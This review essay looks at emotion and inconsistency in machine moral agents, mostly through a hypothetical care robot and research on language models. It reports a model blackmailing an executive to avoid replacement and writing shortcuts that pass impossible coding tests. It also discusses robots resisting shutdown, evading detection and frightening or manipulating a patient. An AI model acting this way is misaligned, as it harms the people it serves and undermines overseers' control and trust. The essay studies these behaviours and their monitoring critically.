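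Vulnerability also gives a machine interests that compete with other people's. If Yoshida and Man's coupled possessor and its partner are both low on energy, eating reduces the possessor's total drive by 2.94 and passing reduces it by 1.47, so it will tend to eat first. When Sanyal increased the energy the agent used in a task where it had to carry food along a corridor, no coupling weight tested led to a rescue, possibly because a rescue was no longer feasible in the time available.

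A robot that protects its own integrity may also resist being switched off. Crable makes the related point that threatening to shut down an AI if it violates moral principles might only encourage it to avoid detection.

Research on people supports the worry that a robot distressed by Patty's distress might just leave the room. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues had people watch a woman who seemed to be receiving electric shocks. Those who felt mainly distress tended to leave when leaving was easy, while those who felt compassion tended to offer to take her place. An unemotional SAM could similarly turn its camera away if its objective depends on the fear that the camera detects. Either way, the designer needs to base the objective on how Patty is really doing, with reports from her and her nurses as a check.

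### Emotion-reading as a tool for manipulation

A robot that treats people's emotions as facts about the situation may also treat them as facts it can change. In the formula at the start of this section, Patty's fear matters only because it makes pressing less effective, not because fear is bad in itself. Suppose that Patty instead obeys when she is frightened, so that fear raises the effect of pressing on avoiding harm to 0.5 + 0.5f. Pressing then scores 0.10 + 0.2f, which is 0.12 if her fear is 0.1 and 0.22 if it is 0.6, so SAM would score higher if it frightened her first.

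A designer could subtract a penalty of v × f for the fear itself. Pressing would then score 0.10 + (0.2 − v)f, so frightening Patty would no longer raise the score if v was above 0.2. The designer could instead add a rule that an estimate of someone's fear may lower an action's score but never raise it. Proving that a program follows this rule would be fairly easy. But SAM might still exploit Patty's loneliness, or her affection for it, so the designer would need similar protection for those emotions. Wilson's fixed prohibition on crying and threats is cruder, but it works regardless of how SAM estimates Patty's emotions.

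Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues warn that someone could set the caring coefficient to reduce other people's welfare, which is essentially what Vanderelst and Winfield did to Walter. This may be hard to detect from an agent's behaviour. Albarracin and colleagues gave some agents a negative weight on their partner's payoff, so that they valued its losses. When two of these spiteful agents played each other, both defected in every round, while two merely selfish agents both defected in 99.9% of rounds. An auditor would have to inspect the weight itself to tell them apart, and a language model may not have a labelled weight to inspect.

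Companies could manipulate people with software that contains no instruction to harm them. Li and colleagues report a concern about "moral mimesis", in which a machine imitates a moral agent while using emotion recognition and personalised feedback to covertly influence people's values and decisions. A SAM that had learned Patty is loneliest in the evening could wait until then to mention that her subscription is about to expire. Everything it said might be true, and its sympathetic tone would make the timing harder to notice.

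One safeguard would be to keep the estimates of Patty's emotions inside the robot, use them only for the current decision, and then delete them. That would prevent the company from studying her moods to find the best time to sell her something. But deleting them would also destroy the record an auditor would need to find out whether SAM had been frightening her into taking her pills.

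## Emotion and inconsistency in language models

Language models fit neither the rational nor the emotion-based design, because nobody wrote out their moral procedure or gave them an emotional module. They have still picked up something of human emotion and inconsistency from the text they learned from. If SAM ran on a language model, its code would contain no weight for Patty's autonomy and no guilt variable, but its training text would contain plenty of guilt, pity and impatience. That text would also reflect people's habit of judging the same case differently when it is reworded.

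Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in mostly human-written text. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so a model that represents emotions predicts better. In post-training, developers teach the model to reply as a character, usually an AI assistant. They can't specify what the character should do in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with patterns it learned from people.

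Models can learn biases in the same way. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, note that models tend to reproduce the most frequent wording patterns in their training text. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports that even two old OpenAI models, davinci-002 and davinci-003, judged the trolley and footbridge cases differently, as people do.

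### Emotion vectors

As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of layers. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They worked as follows:

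1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences each emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion.
3. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
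4. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions.
5. They removed the main patterns of variation found in emotionally neutral text, because these sometimes distorted the measurements.

For each emotion, the result is an emotion vector, a direction in the space of possible activations. Suppose, to simplify, that activations consisted of only two numbers. If the desperate stories averaged (5, 2) and the stories for all emotions averaged (3, 2), the vector for desperation would be the difference, (2, 0). Any text that raised the first number would score higher for desperation.

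The vectors respond to more than emotional words. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from someone who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so.

Similar emotions also had similar vectors. The vectors differed most along a dimension from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which had a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. A second dimension, roughly from quiet to intense emotions, had a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, since a much simpler program might find a similar structure in the words themselves. The structure shows that the model has learned information also found in a good dictionary, namely how emotion concepts relate to one another.

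### Steering the model's preferences

To find out whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers used steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations while it processes text:

steered activation = original activation + strength × vector

The strength is relative to the average size of the activations, so at a strength of 0.5 the added vector is half as long as a typical activation. Subtracting an emotion's vector steers the model away from that emotion.

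Their first steering experiment concerned preferences. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between every pair, in both orders, which took 4,032 questions. They gave each activity an Elo score, a chess rating that rises when a player wins, and by more when the opponent is strong. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

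Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low scores (−0.74). Because these correlations alone don't show that the vectors affect the model's choices, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities but not the other half. Adding the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

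On the usual Elo scale, gaining 212 points would raise an activity's chance of being chosen over an equal rival from 50% to about 77%, while losing 303 points would lower it to about 15%. Among the 35 vectors tested, those with the strongest correlations in the first part also tended to have the largest effects in the second. The steering applied only to the words describing particular activities, so it changed how the model ranked those activities without putting it into a general mood.

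### Blackmail and cheating

What a model does under pressure matters more than which harmless tasks it prefers. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, describes two tests of this. In one, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company, and reads that the company is about to replace it with another AI system and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Across a set of such scenarios, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive, or someone in a similar position, in 22% of runs. The released version rarely does so.

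The "desperate" vector became active when the model read desperate emails from the executive. Its activation rose again as the model reasoned that it had only seven minutes left and chose blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. Steering towards "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering towards "calm" made it less common. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that the rate rose from 22% to 72% when the model was steered towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when it was steered in the opposite direction.

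Other emotions had less predictable effects. A moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but a large amount led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail. Arkin wanted robots without fear, but here something like nervousness seems to have restrained the model.

In the second test, the model had to complete programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet, such as a time limit for adding up a list of numbers. The model found that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on lists without it. The "desperate" vector rose after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating across a set of similar tasks, and steering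 towards "calm" reduced it.

When the researchers reduced "calm", the model cheated more, with outbursts in capital letters. When they increased "desperate", cheating rose just as much, but some of the written reasoning looked composed and methodical, with no sign that anything was wrong. The emotion a language model displays can therefore differ from its internal state, as it can in a robot that cries on cue.

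These experiments are good evidence that the vectors can cause misconduct, but weaker evidence about what caused the original 22%. Steering the model strongly towards calm might prevent blackmail even if desperation had nothing to do with it, just as a sedative might stop a burglar motivated by greed. The rise and fall of the "desperate" vector in unsteered runs makes desperation a plausible cause, but the vector might also rise because the model is about to write something desperate.

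### The user's emotion and the assistant's

SAM has separate variables for its own guilt and its estimate of Patty's fear, and each always refers to the same individual. Claude's emotion vectors instead track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, regardless of whose it is. While Claude writes a story, for example, they follow the character's emotions.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone. In one, a user cheerfully plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep. The researchers measured the vectors at the end of the user's message and again at the marker that opens the assistant's reply. The correlation between the two sets of measurements was only 0.11. The measurements at the marker predicted the reply's emotional content better (0.87) than those at the end of the user's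 message (0.59). The "loving" vector rose at the marker in all eight cases.

The vectors do not always represent the user's emotion during the user's message and the assistant's during the reply. In another version of the Tylenol message, the user feels great and asks for help getting more. When the dose was 8,000 milligrams, a "terrified" vector rose while the model was still processing the user's message, although the user expressed no fear. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret this as the model's assessment of the situation.

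They found no evidence that the assistant has an emotional state stored in persistent activity. A language model can attend to earlier tokens and infer at each step what the assistant's emotional state should be. In one test, two prompts gave the same description of a couple's anniversary party plans, but the marriage had recently been going very well in one and very badly in the other. The model's later layers carried this difference forward, and the "happy" vector was much more active before the reply to the happy couple.

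This blurs the line between a machine's internal state and its environment. Suppose SAM quarrels with Patty in the morning. If SAM has a guilt variable, it stays guilty even if someone erases its record of the quarrel. If SAM is a language model like the one Sofroniew and colleagues studied, erasing the quarrel from the conversation removes the effect, and inserting a quarrel that never happened may create one. The conversation is both its record of its surroundings and the nearest thing it has to a mood. It was hard to decide whether the quarrel was part of the case for the SAM with a guilt variable. For the language model, the quarrel is part of the case because two conversations are the same input only if their whole text is the same.

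The same feature complicates Anthropic's proposal to monitor the vectors and treat a spike in desperation or panic as an early warning of misconduct. In one test message, a user had been unemployed for 18 months, had no savings and had just received an eviction notice. The "desperate" vector was active just before the model replied, even though the model wasn't about to misbehave. If SAM looked after many frightened and lonely people, a monitor that tracked only this vector would raise a lot of false alarms. It would have to distinguish a model responding to someone's desperation from one about to act desperately.

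Anthropic also advises against training models to hide emotional expression, because this may leave the emotion vectors in place and teach the model to conceal them. It prefers to choose pretraining text with more examples of resilience and composure. The company calls the work an early step and has not yet shown that a model trained on such text behaves better.

### Whether these states are emotions

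Sofroniew and colleagues say the model has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on people under the influence of an emotion and driven by representations of emotion concepts. They stress that this does not imply the model feels anything, and that the mechanism may differ greatly from the one in human brains. They say emotion concepts have no special status in the model, since the same method could find vectors for hunger or soreness. The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that many people on social media still accused Anthropic of treating software as if it were human.

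The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross make a more careful objection. They think an emotion must interpret a situation flexibly and then reorganise how the system processes what follows. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares a person to act for the length of an episode. They accept that Claude evaluates context in a way somewhat like appraisal. But human brain studies have not found a consistent pattern of activity for each emotion, so in their view a consistent "afraid" vector looks more like a learned concept of fear than a state of fear.

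This part of their argument is not very strong. The brain studies combined results from many people, while Sofroniew and colleagues studied a single network. Averaging over 1,200 stories produces one vector per emotion even if the cases vary a great deal. We can therefore infer little from the vector's existence about how uniform the model's responses are.

Their second argument is better. Goldenberg and Gross say that the "desperate" vector changes what the model writes in the same way as any other feature of the context. The network performs the same fixed sequence of computations for each token, whichever vector is active, and nothing in it speeds up or narrows. It's less clear that nothing narrows. A language model has a mechanism, also called attention, that uses the content to determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. Researchers could steer the model towards fear and measure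 whether its attention concentrates on threatening words. Goldenberg and Gross ask for roughly this kind of evidence, and say they would accept emotions in a language model if it showed a sustained reorganisation of processing.

Their standard would also exclude SAM's guilt variable, which only adjusts one score. Both qualify in part under the looser definition of a functional emotion. SAM's designer chose what guilt would do and could prove that it never outweighs a serious danger. But nobody chose to make desperation encourage blackmail, and Anthropic discovered the connection only by experiment. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on Claude without the company's help because they cannot inspect its activations.

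### Emotional prompts

Ordinary users can influence a model through emotional language, without steering its activations. In 2023, Cheng Li and colleagues found that adding a sentence such as "This is very important to my career" to a request often improved language models' performance. They called the technique EmotionPrompt. Mikhail Mozikov and colleagues (2024) used prompts to assign models an emotion before having them play bargaining games and answer ethical dilemmas. The emotion changed the models' choices, though often not in the way it would change a person's. In some games, cooperation fell even when the emotion was positive.

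The study of Claude suggests how such prompts might work, since emotional messages activate the same vectors that affect behaviour under steering. But the researchers changed the vectors directly in the blackmail and cheating experiments, so those results do not show how much an upset user would change the model's choices. If Patty's tears made SAM gentler, that could be a sensible response to evidence about how she feels. But SAM might also become more willing to falsify her medication record so that the day's doses looked complete, which would resemble the cheating in the impossible coding test.

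### Omission bias and the word "no"

Suppose Patty has refused her pill, and someone asks a language model, "Will you phone her doctor?" In a second version, the phone will call the doctor automatically at noon, and the model is asked, "Will you cancel the call?" If the model answers "no" both times, the doctor is informed only in the second version. Its answers consistently favour inaction, not a particular outcome. People show the same pattern, known as omission bias.

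*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias.

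A second study, with 490 participants, found the omission bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when the question was reworded to reverse what "no" meant, a bias that people did not have. Such a model might answer "no" to both "Will you phone her doctor?" and "Will you leave her doctor out of this?", even though the second answer means phoning him. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that both biases persisted in more naturalistic dilemmas.

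Copying human text could explain why models have an omission bias, but it less easily explains why their bias is stronger than people's. It explains the bias towards "no" even less well, since the people tested did not have it. Post-training is an obvious possible cause, because it repeatedly trains models to refuse harmful requests.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the newest and largest test in *OMIT the Action*. They wrote 218 dilemmas, each in two versions like the two questions about Patty's doctor, and tested 13 models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, choosing inaction in both versions of 6% of the dilemmas. The smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 that they tested had the highest, at 55%. The rate was 12% for Grok 4.3 and 18% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the emotion vectors. Within each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. In the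 Llama 3.1 family, for example, the rate was 49% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one.

A model with a low rate can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose action in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas, which is just as inconsistent in terms of outcomes. Its answers favoured the same outcome in 71% of the dilemmas, compared with 84% for the larger Llama.

The rates also overstate how often this happens in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a language model answer 657 dilemmas as a utilitarian, a Kantian and three other kinds of moral philosopher, and kept only those in which at least two of these characters consistently favoured opposite outcomes. In their main group of eight models, the average rate of omission bias was 30% on the selected dilemmas but about 17% on a random sample from the full set. For five additional models, including Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet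 4.5, the average was 17% on the selected dilemmas and 8% on the random sample.

The test also always pairs inaction with the answer "no", so a model that simply tends to say "no" would appear to have an omission bias. Cheung and colleagues found that tendency in every model they tested except GPT-4o, which has the lowest rate here. One model is weak evidence. To separate the two biases, researchers would need to include questions in which "yes" means doing nothing.

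Some people would also defend answering "no" twice. In one dilemma, a friend knows how to kill a badly injured deer humanely. Someone might be unwilling to order the killing and equally unwilling to stop the friend who has decided to do it. This is a respectable position if the person thinks acts and omissions differ morally. The defense is less convincing for a model that gives opposite advice about an operation depending only on whether the hospital has already scheduled it.

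### Rewording and the choice between patients

Much smaller changes than these can also affect a model's answers. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that answers were highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the moral judgements of language models could not be upheld, because the way researchers presented the options had influenced the results.

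*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on choices between two patients who need the same kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times.

The models nearly always gave the same answer when a question was repeated. Across the questions, 17% of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with 0.2% to 6% for the models. Dickerson and colleagues think such uniform answers misrepresent a question on which reasonable people disagree. But the human figure combines the answers of many people, each of whom might also give the same answer if asked 60 times. A defender of rational machines would count the models' consistency as an advantage, but, as with identical copies of SAM, the same kind of patient would lose out in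 every hospital that used the same model.

Models that answered a repeated prompt consistently could still change their answers when the same case was presented differently. When the researchers described Patient B before Patient A, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its preferred patient in 5 of the 14 cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 3, whereas Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed theirs. Nearly all the changes in this and similar tests involved patients with different numbers of dependants.

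A second experiment used eight profiles of patients who were young or old, drank rarely or often, and were healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but they sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank often and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always favoured the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always favoured the one who drank less. These models' rankings were coherent, but a single fact overrode all the others.

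For some models, the overriding fact depended on whether earlier answers were still in the conversation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they were, but put age first when each question came in a new conversation. An older patient who rarely drinks could therefore be denied the kidney because the doctor started a new conversation.

Disagreeing with the human majority is not itself a moral error, because the participants had no specified medical training and the majority could be wrong to penalise drinkers. The changes between conversations are harder to excuse, since no plausible moral standard makes a patient's claim to a kidney depend on the chat history.

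### Missing indecision

Dickerson and colleagues then let people and models toss a coin instead of choosing. People used the option fairly evenly across the questions, while most models rarely or never used it. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people. The researchers also replaced the coin with statements that both patients deserved the kidney, that neither did, that they were too similar, or that the model needed more information, but the models still rarely declined to choose.

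In *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State article, Hadi Hosseini suggests that people may toss the coin because they don't want to accept agency. If so, some human indecision just avoids responsibility, and a model without it loses nothing valuable. But indecision can also indicate that a case is close, which is when Eckersley would have a machine ask a person. A language model that almost never expresses doubt doesn't give a hospital that signal.

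### Which models the studies cover

Most of these findings come from models that companies have since replaced.

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Cheung and colleagues | GPT-4o, among others; an early version of the paper lists GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 |
| Dickerson and colleagues | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 |
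| Lee and colleagues | Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3.5 (two sizes of each), GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek Chat, GLM-4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4.3 |

Lee and colleagues come closest to checking the older results on newer models, and they still found omission bias. The newest model tested for indecision was Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was the only model whose choices on the 14 questions stayed the same through every change of order and chat history, which might be an early sign of improvement. None of the four studies covers the most capable models available in October 2026, so they can't establish whether those models still have these faults.

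### Attempts to make models more consistent

Lee and colleagues tried four instructions that might reduce omission bias. The table shows the average results for their main group of eight models.

| Instruction | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40% | 5% | 54% |
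| Answer, imagine the reversed version, answer again | 57% | 1% | 42% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 21% | 11% | 68% |

The two instructions to reason before answering helped on average, but the two to answer first made matters worse, perhaps because the model then justified its initial "no". People do not seem to benefit as easily from reflection. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that delaying people and telling them to reflect did not change framing effects.

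Even the better instructions did not work for every model. Thinking step by step reduced omission bias in all eight models, but the larger Llama more often chose action both times, and its overall consistency fell from 84% to 75%. Asking the smaller Llama to state a principle first raised its omission bias from 49% to 90%. A designer who wanted to use such an instruction in SAM would have to test it on SAM's own model and retest it after each update.

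Dickerson and colleagues tried further training instead. They took choices that 132 people had made about kidneys, used 30 from each person to train four smaller models, and tested the models on the remaining 10. Training raised the best model, Qwen3 14B, from 58% to 77% accuracy in predicting the choices, and from 45% to 66% when people could also choose to toss a coin. A simple decision tree, a program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well on the same data.

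None of the four models tossed the coin before training. After training, they tossed it in a substantial share of cases, but more than 60% of those tosses came in cases where the person had chosen a patient. In cases where the person had tossed the coin, the models chose a patient more than 75% of the time.

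## Whether people accept emotional agents more readily

Designers who build emotion into machines often expect people to accept those machines more readily. "Accept" can mean at least four things. Patty might let SAM decide what to do about her refusal. She might approve of what it does. She might trust it enough to rely on its advice next time without checking. A visitor who only watches SAM might find it believable, meaning that it behaves as a living creature would. People can accept an agent in one of these senses but not another, just as viewers may find a film villain believable but would not let him decide who gets a kidney.

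In most experiments on acceptance, researchers describe a human to some participants and a machine to others, then compare the ratings. But a human doctor differs from a computer in more than feelings, since she also has a licence, a face and a career to lose. These comparisons therefore can't show whether people would accept the computer more readily if it had emotions. Only a few studies vary the emotions a machine has, or seems to have, while keeping the rest of the machine the same.

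### Experiments that vary the machine's emotion

Headleand's (2016) doctoral thesis at Bangor University, *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters*, tested how emotions affected the believability of simulated people. The characters fled from danger towards the exits in a crowd, where some got hurt and others might stop to help them. Headleand made three crowds, biased towards egoism, altruism or utilitarianism, and gave each character an emotional state that blended with its other motives. He then copied each crowd and disabled the emotions in the copy. In an online survey, 51 people watched all six versions, guessed which ethical outlook each one showed, and rated how believable it was from 1 to 5.

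Participants guessed the characters' ethics correctly about as often with emotion (66% of the time) as without it (65%), when chance alone would give 33%. Emotion made the behaviour more believable, raising the average rating from 2.9 to 3.4. Few participants explained their ratings, but some called the emotionless characters robotic, and one wrote of the emotional ones that "they take time to make a decision".

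Some of this advantage may come from how Headleand made the videos. He adjusted the complete characters by eye over 129 simulations until they moved convincingly, but he made the emotionless ones just by removing a layer. Emotionless characters tuned with the same care might have looked better. Participants also judged only how the characters looked. Headleand did not ask whether they would trust such a character or let it decide anything.

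In one experiment from *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), the psychologists Bigman and Gray had 240 people read about Jason, a child who has been hit by a car and is probably paralysed for life. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. A computer called HealthComp will decide whether to operate. Half of the participants heard HealthComp say in a flat voice that it had no emotions. The others heard it say in an expressive voice that it could experience them. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they would permit HealthComp to make the decision.

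The emotional version scored 2.43 and the flat one 2.29, which is not a significant difference. The published figures are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.14 points to a gain of about 0.42, so a modest benefit remains possible. The voice also wasn't very convincing, as participants' ratings of HealthComp's ability to feel rose only from 1.14 to 1.95 out of 5. A machine that people believed had feelings might score higher or lower.

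Bigman and Gray suspect that the emotional voice had two opposite effects. It led people to attribute more of a mind to HealthComp, which was associated with higher permissibility ratings. After adjusting for this, they found that the emotional version was rated less permissible than the flat one. They suggest that a machine that seems to feel unnerves people, and that this cancelled the gain. Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had reported in 2012 that a computer described as able to feel unnerved people more than one described as able to plan and act. The explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because no ratings of unease were reported for the HealthComp experiment.

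### Letting a machine decide

Bigman and Gray mostly compared a human with a machine in their other experiments. They recruited participants from the United States and Canada through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant read about only one of the two decision-makers. The table gives the average permissibility ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| Decision | People recruited | Human | Machine |
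|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 242 | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole for prisoners | 241 | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Jason's operation, which kills him | 240 | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| A missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 242 | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same strike, with either that result or a successful one | 485 | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| Jason's operation, which cures him | 239 | 3.43 | 2.71 |

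People preferred the human every time, even when the machine made the same choice with the same good result, so they objected to more than the chance that a machine would choose badly.

The missile strike experiment also gives indirect evidence about emotion. In the original version, participants read that the computer was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that the colonel had plenty of it. Bigman and Gray then repeated the experiment with 243 people and left those descriptions out. The ratings hardly changed, at 2.77 for the colonel and 1.65 for the computer. Participants seem to have assumed that the computer felt nothing, because they rated its capacity for feeling at 1.08 out of 5 even without the description.

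To explain the aversion, Bigman and Gray use a common theory of how people perceive minds. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes the theory's two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the ability to plan and act, which people connect with responsibility. Experience is the ability to feel things such as pain or guilt, which people connect with a right to decent treatment. On this theory, a robot that can suffer might get more sympathy, but there is no obvious reason why people would give it more authority.

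Bigman and Gray found that ratings of perceived agency and experience statistically accounted for much of the gap between human and machine. Agency accounted for more of it in the parole case, and experience for more in the missile case. When Jason's operation succeeded, only agency made a significant contribution. April Young and Andrew Monroe also reported in 2019 that people's inferences about an AI's mind predicted how far they accepted its behaviour in sacrificial dilemmas. These links are weaker evidence than an experiment that changed the machine would provide. People who already like the idea of machine judges may credit them with richer minds, and the colonel differs from the computer in many ways that the ratings don't capture.

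Two of Bigman and Gray's results suggest easier ways to reduce the aversion than giving a machine feelings. When 100 people were asked who should decide about Jason's operation, 64 picked the doctor with advice from HealthComp, 32 picked the doctor alone, and 4 picked HealthComp alone. In another experiment, 201 people chose between the doctor and HealthComp. Only 7% chose HealthComp when both had a success rate of 75%, but 72% did when HealthComp's rate was 95%.

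That large effect depended on seeing the two decision-makers side by side. When 482 other people each rated a single decision-maker, a success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no significant difference, and the doctor still scored higher overall (2.94 to 2.49). Patty probably won't see SAM's success rate next to a nurse's, so a good record may not be enough to persuade her.

### Approving what a machine does

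A person can object to a machine making a decision and still approve of the decision, or the other way round. The best-known work on approval is a 2015 experiment by Bertram Malle and his colleagues, which used a trolley case where a human or a robot could sacrifice one person to save four. Far fewer people thought the sacrifice was wrong when the robot made it. Participants blamed the human more for sacrificing someone than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot about equally either way. The experiment did not vary emotion.

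People may expect a machine to choose whatever saves the most lives because they think it has no feelings to stop it. If so, they should be less willing to accept such choices from a robot that looks more human. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (Laakasuo, 2023) describes a later set of studies by Malle's group that fits this idea. In two of the three studies, people applied different standards to a mechanical-looking robot and a human, but judged a humanoid robot much as they judged the human. A designer who gives SAM a face to make it more acceptable may therefore find that people condemn it for choices they would have tolerated from a mechanical-looking robot.

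The pattern is not reliable, however. In *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) gave 195 undergraduates the switch version of the trolley problem, with either a railway worker or an AI program in charge. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's behaviour as less moral than the worker's (53 against 62) and gave it more blame (44 against 32), whether or not it diverted the trolley. But they did not rate its behaviour as significantly less permissible or more wrong, so whether they judged the AI more harshly depended on the measure.

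Another 194 undergraduates read the footbridge case. They rated the morality of pushing the man at 38 and of leaving him alone at 64, and it made no significant difference whether the agent was a human or an AI. A third experiment, which brought the total to 626 people, produced the same results for both cases. These participants apparently didn't care whether the agent who pushed could feel horror, even though pushing is the act that horrifies people most.

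In driving dilemmas, an agent's choice can change people's views on whether it was permissible for that agent to decide. Dong, You and Li (2025), in *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, used a Chinese survey platform to ask people about a car that has lost control and will hit two pedestrians unless it swerves. Participants rated how permissible it was for a human driver or an AI to decide, once before they learned what happened and once after. In the first experiment, with 254 people, swerving killed one other pedestrian. Averaged over the two ratings, participants gave the human 4.02 out of 5 for swerving and 3.03 for staying in lane, and gave the AI 2.94 and 2.43.

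In the second experiment, with 269 people, swerving sent the car off a cliff and killed the driver. Participants first rated the human 1.73 points above the AI, but the gap fell to 0.85 once they knew the decision. Much of the change came from cases in which the car stayed in its lane and saved its driver, where the human's rating dropped from 4.03 to 2.92 and the AI's rose from 2.24 to 2.77.

Participants also reported more contempt, anger, disgust and fear towards the AI than towards the human when the car went off the cliff. This may be because the human who swerves sacrifices his own life while the AI sacrifices someone else's, rather than because the AI lacks feeling. Dong and colleagues measured the participants' emotions but did not vary the AI's.

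The book *How Humans Judge Machines* compares Americans' reactions to dozens of scenarios about people and machines. It offers a more general explanation, concluding that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If that is right, a machine may gain little from showing that it means well or feels sorry. For example, Patty might forgive a nurse who badgered her out of concern, but judge SAM only by how the morning went.

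### When the patient refuses her medicine

Some of this research deals with almost exactly Patty's situation. Michael Laakasuo and his colleagues ran six studies in which a doctor orders a human or robot nurse to medicate a patient by force. According to the summary in *Ethics 4.0* (Soares, Piçarra and colleagues, 2023), people found it equally acceptable for a human or a robot to respect the patient's refusal, but less acceptable for a robot than for a human to medicate the patient by force. They also trusted the human more than the robot, whichever choice the nurse made.

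Soares and colleagues adapted the scenario for 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, and removed the use of force. The human or robot carer explained either the benefits of taking the medicine or the harm of missing it, and then either accepted the patient's refusal or put the patient's health first. Participants approved more of the carer who accepted the refusal and saw that carer as warmer, but also as less competent and less trustworthy. They rated the human as warmer and more responsible than the robot.

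A hospital would therefore get different answers if it asked patients' families whether they approved of SAM's gentleness and whether they trusted SAM. A designer who added guilt so that SAM backed off more often might raise one rating and lower the other. Both sets of studies compared a human with a robot, so they don't show how people would react if the robot backed off because of something like guilt.

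### The moral uncanny valley

An emotional robot usually needs a face or a body to express its emotions, and its appearance alone can affect people's judgements. Robots that look almost human strike many people as creepy. Researchers call this the uncanny valley because a graph of how much people like robots rises with human likeness and then dips sharply just before it reaches real humans.

Laakasuo's group looked for a moral version of this effect. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception* describes an early study in which participants read trolley-like stories about a human, an ordinary robot, a somewhat humanoid robot called iRobot or a very humanoid one called iClooney. Participants judged the humanoid robots' decisions less ethical than the same decisions by the human or the ordinary robot.

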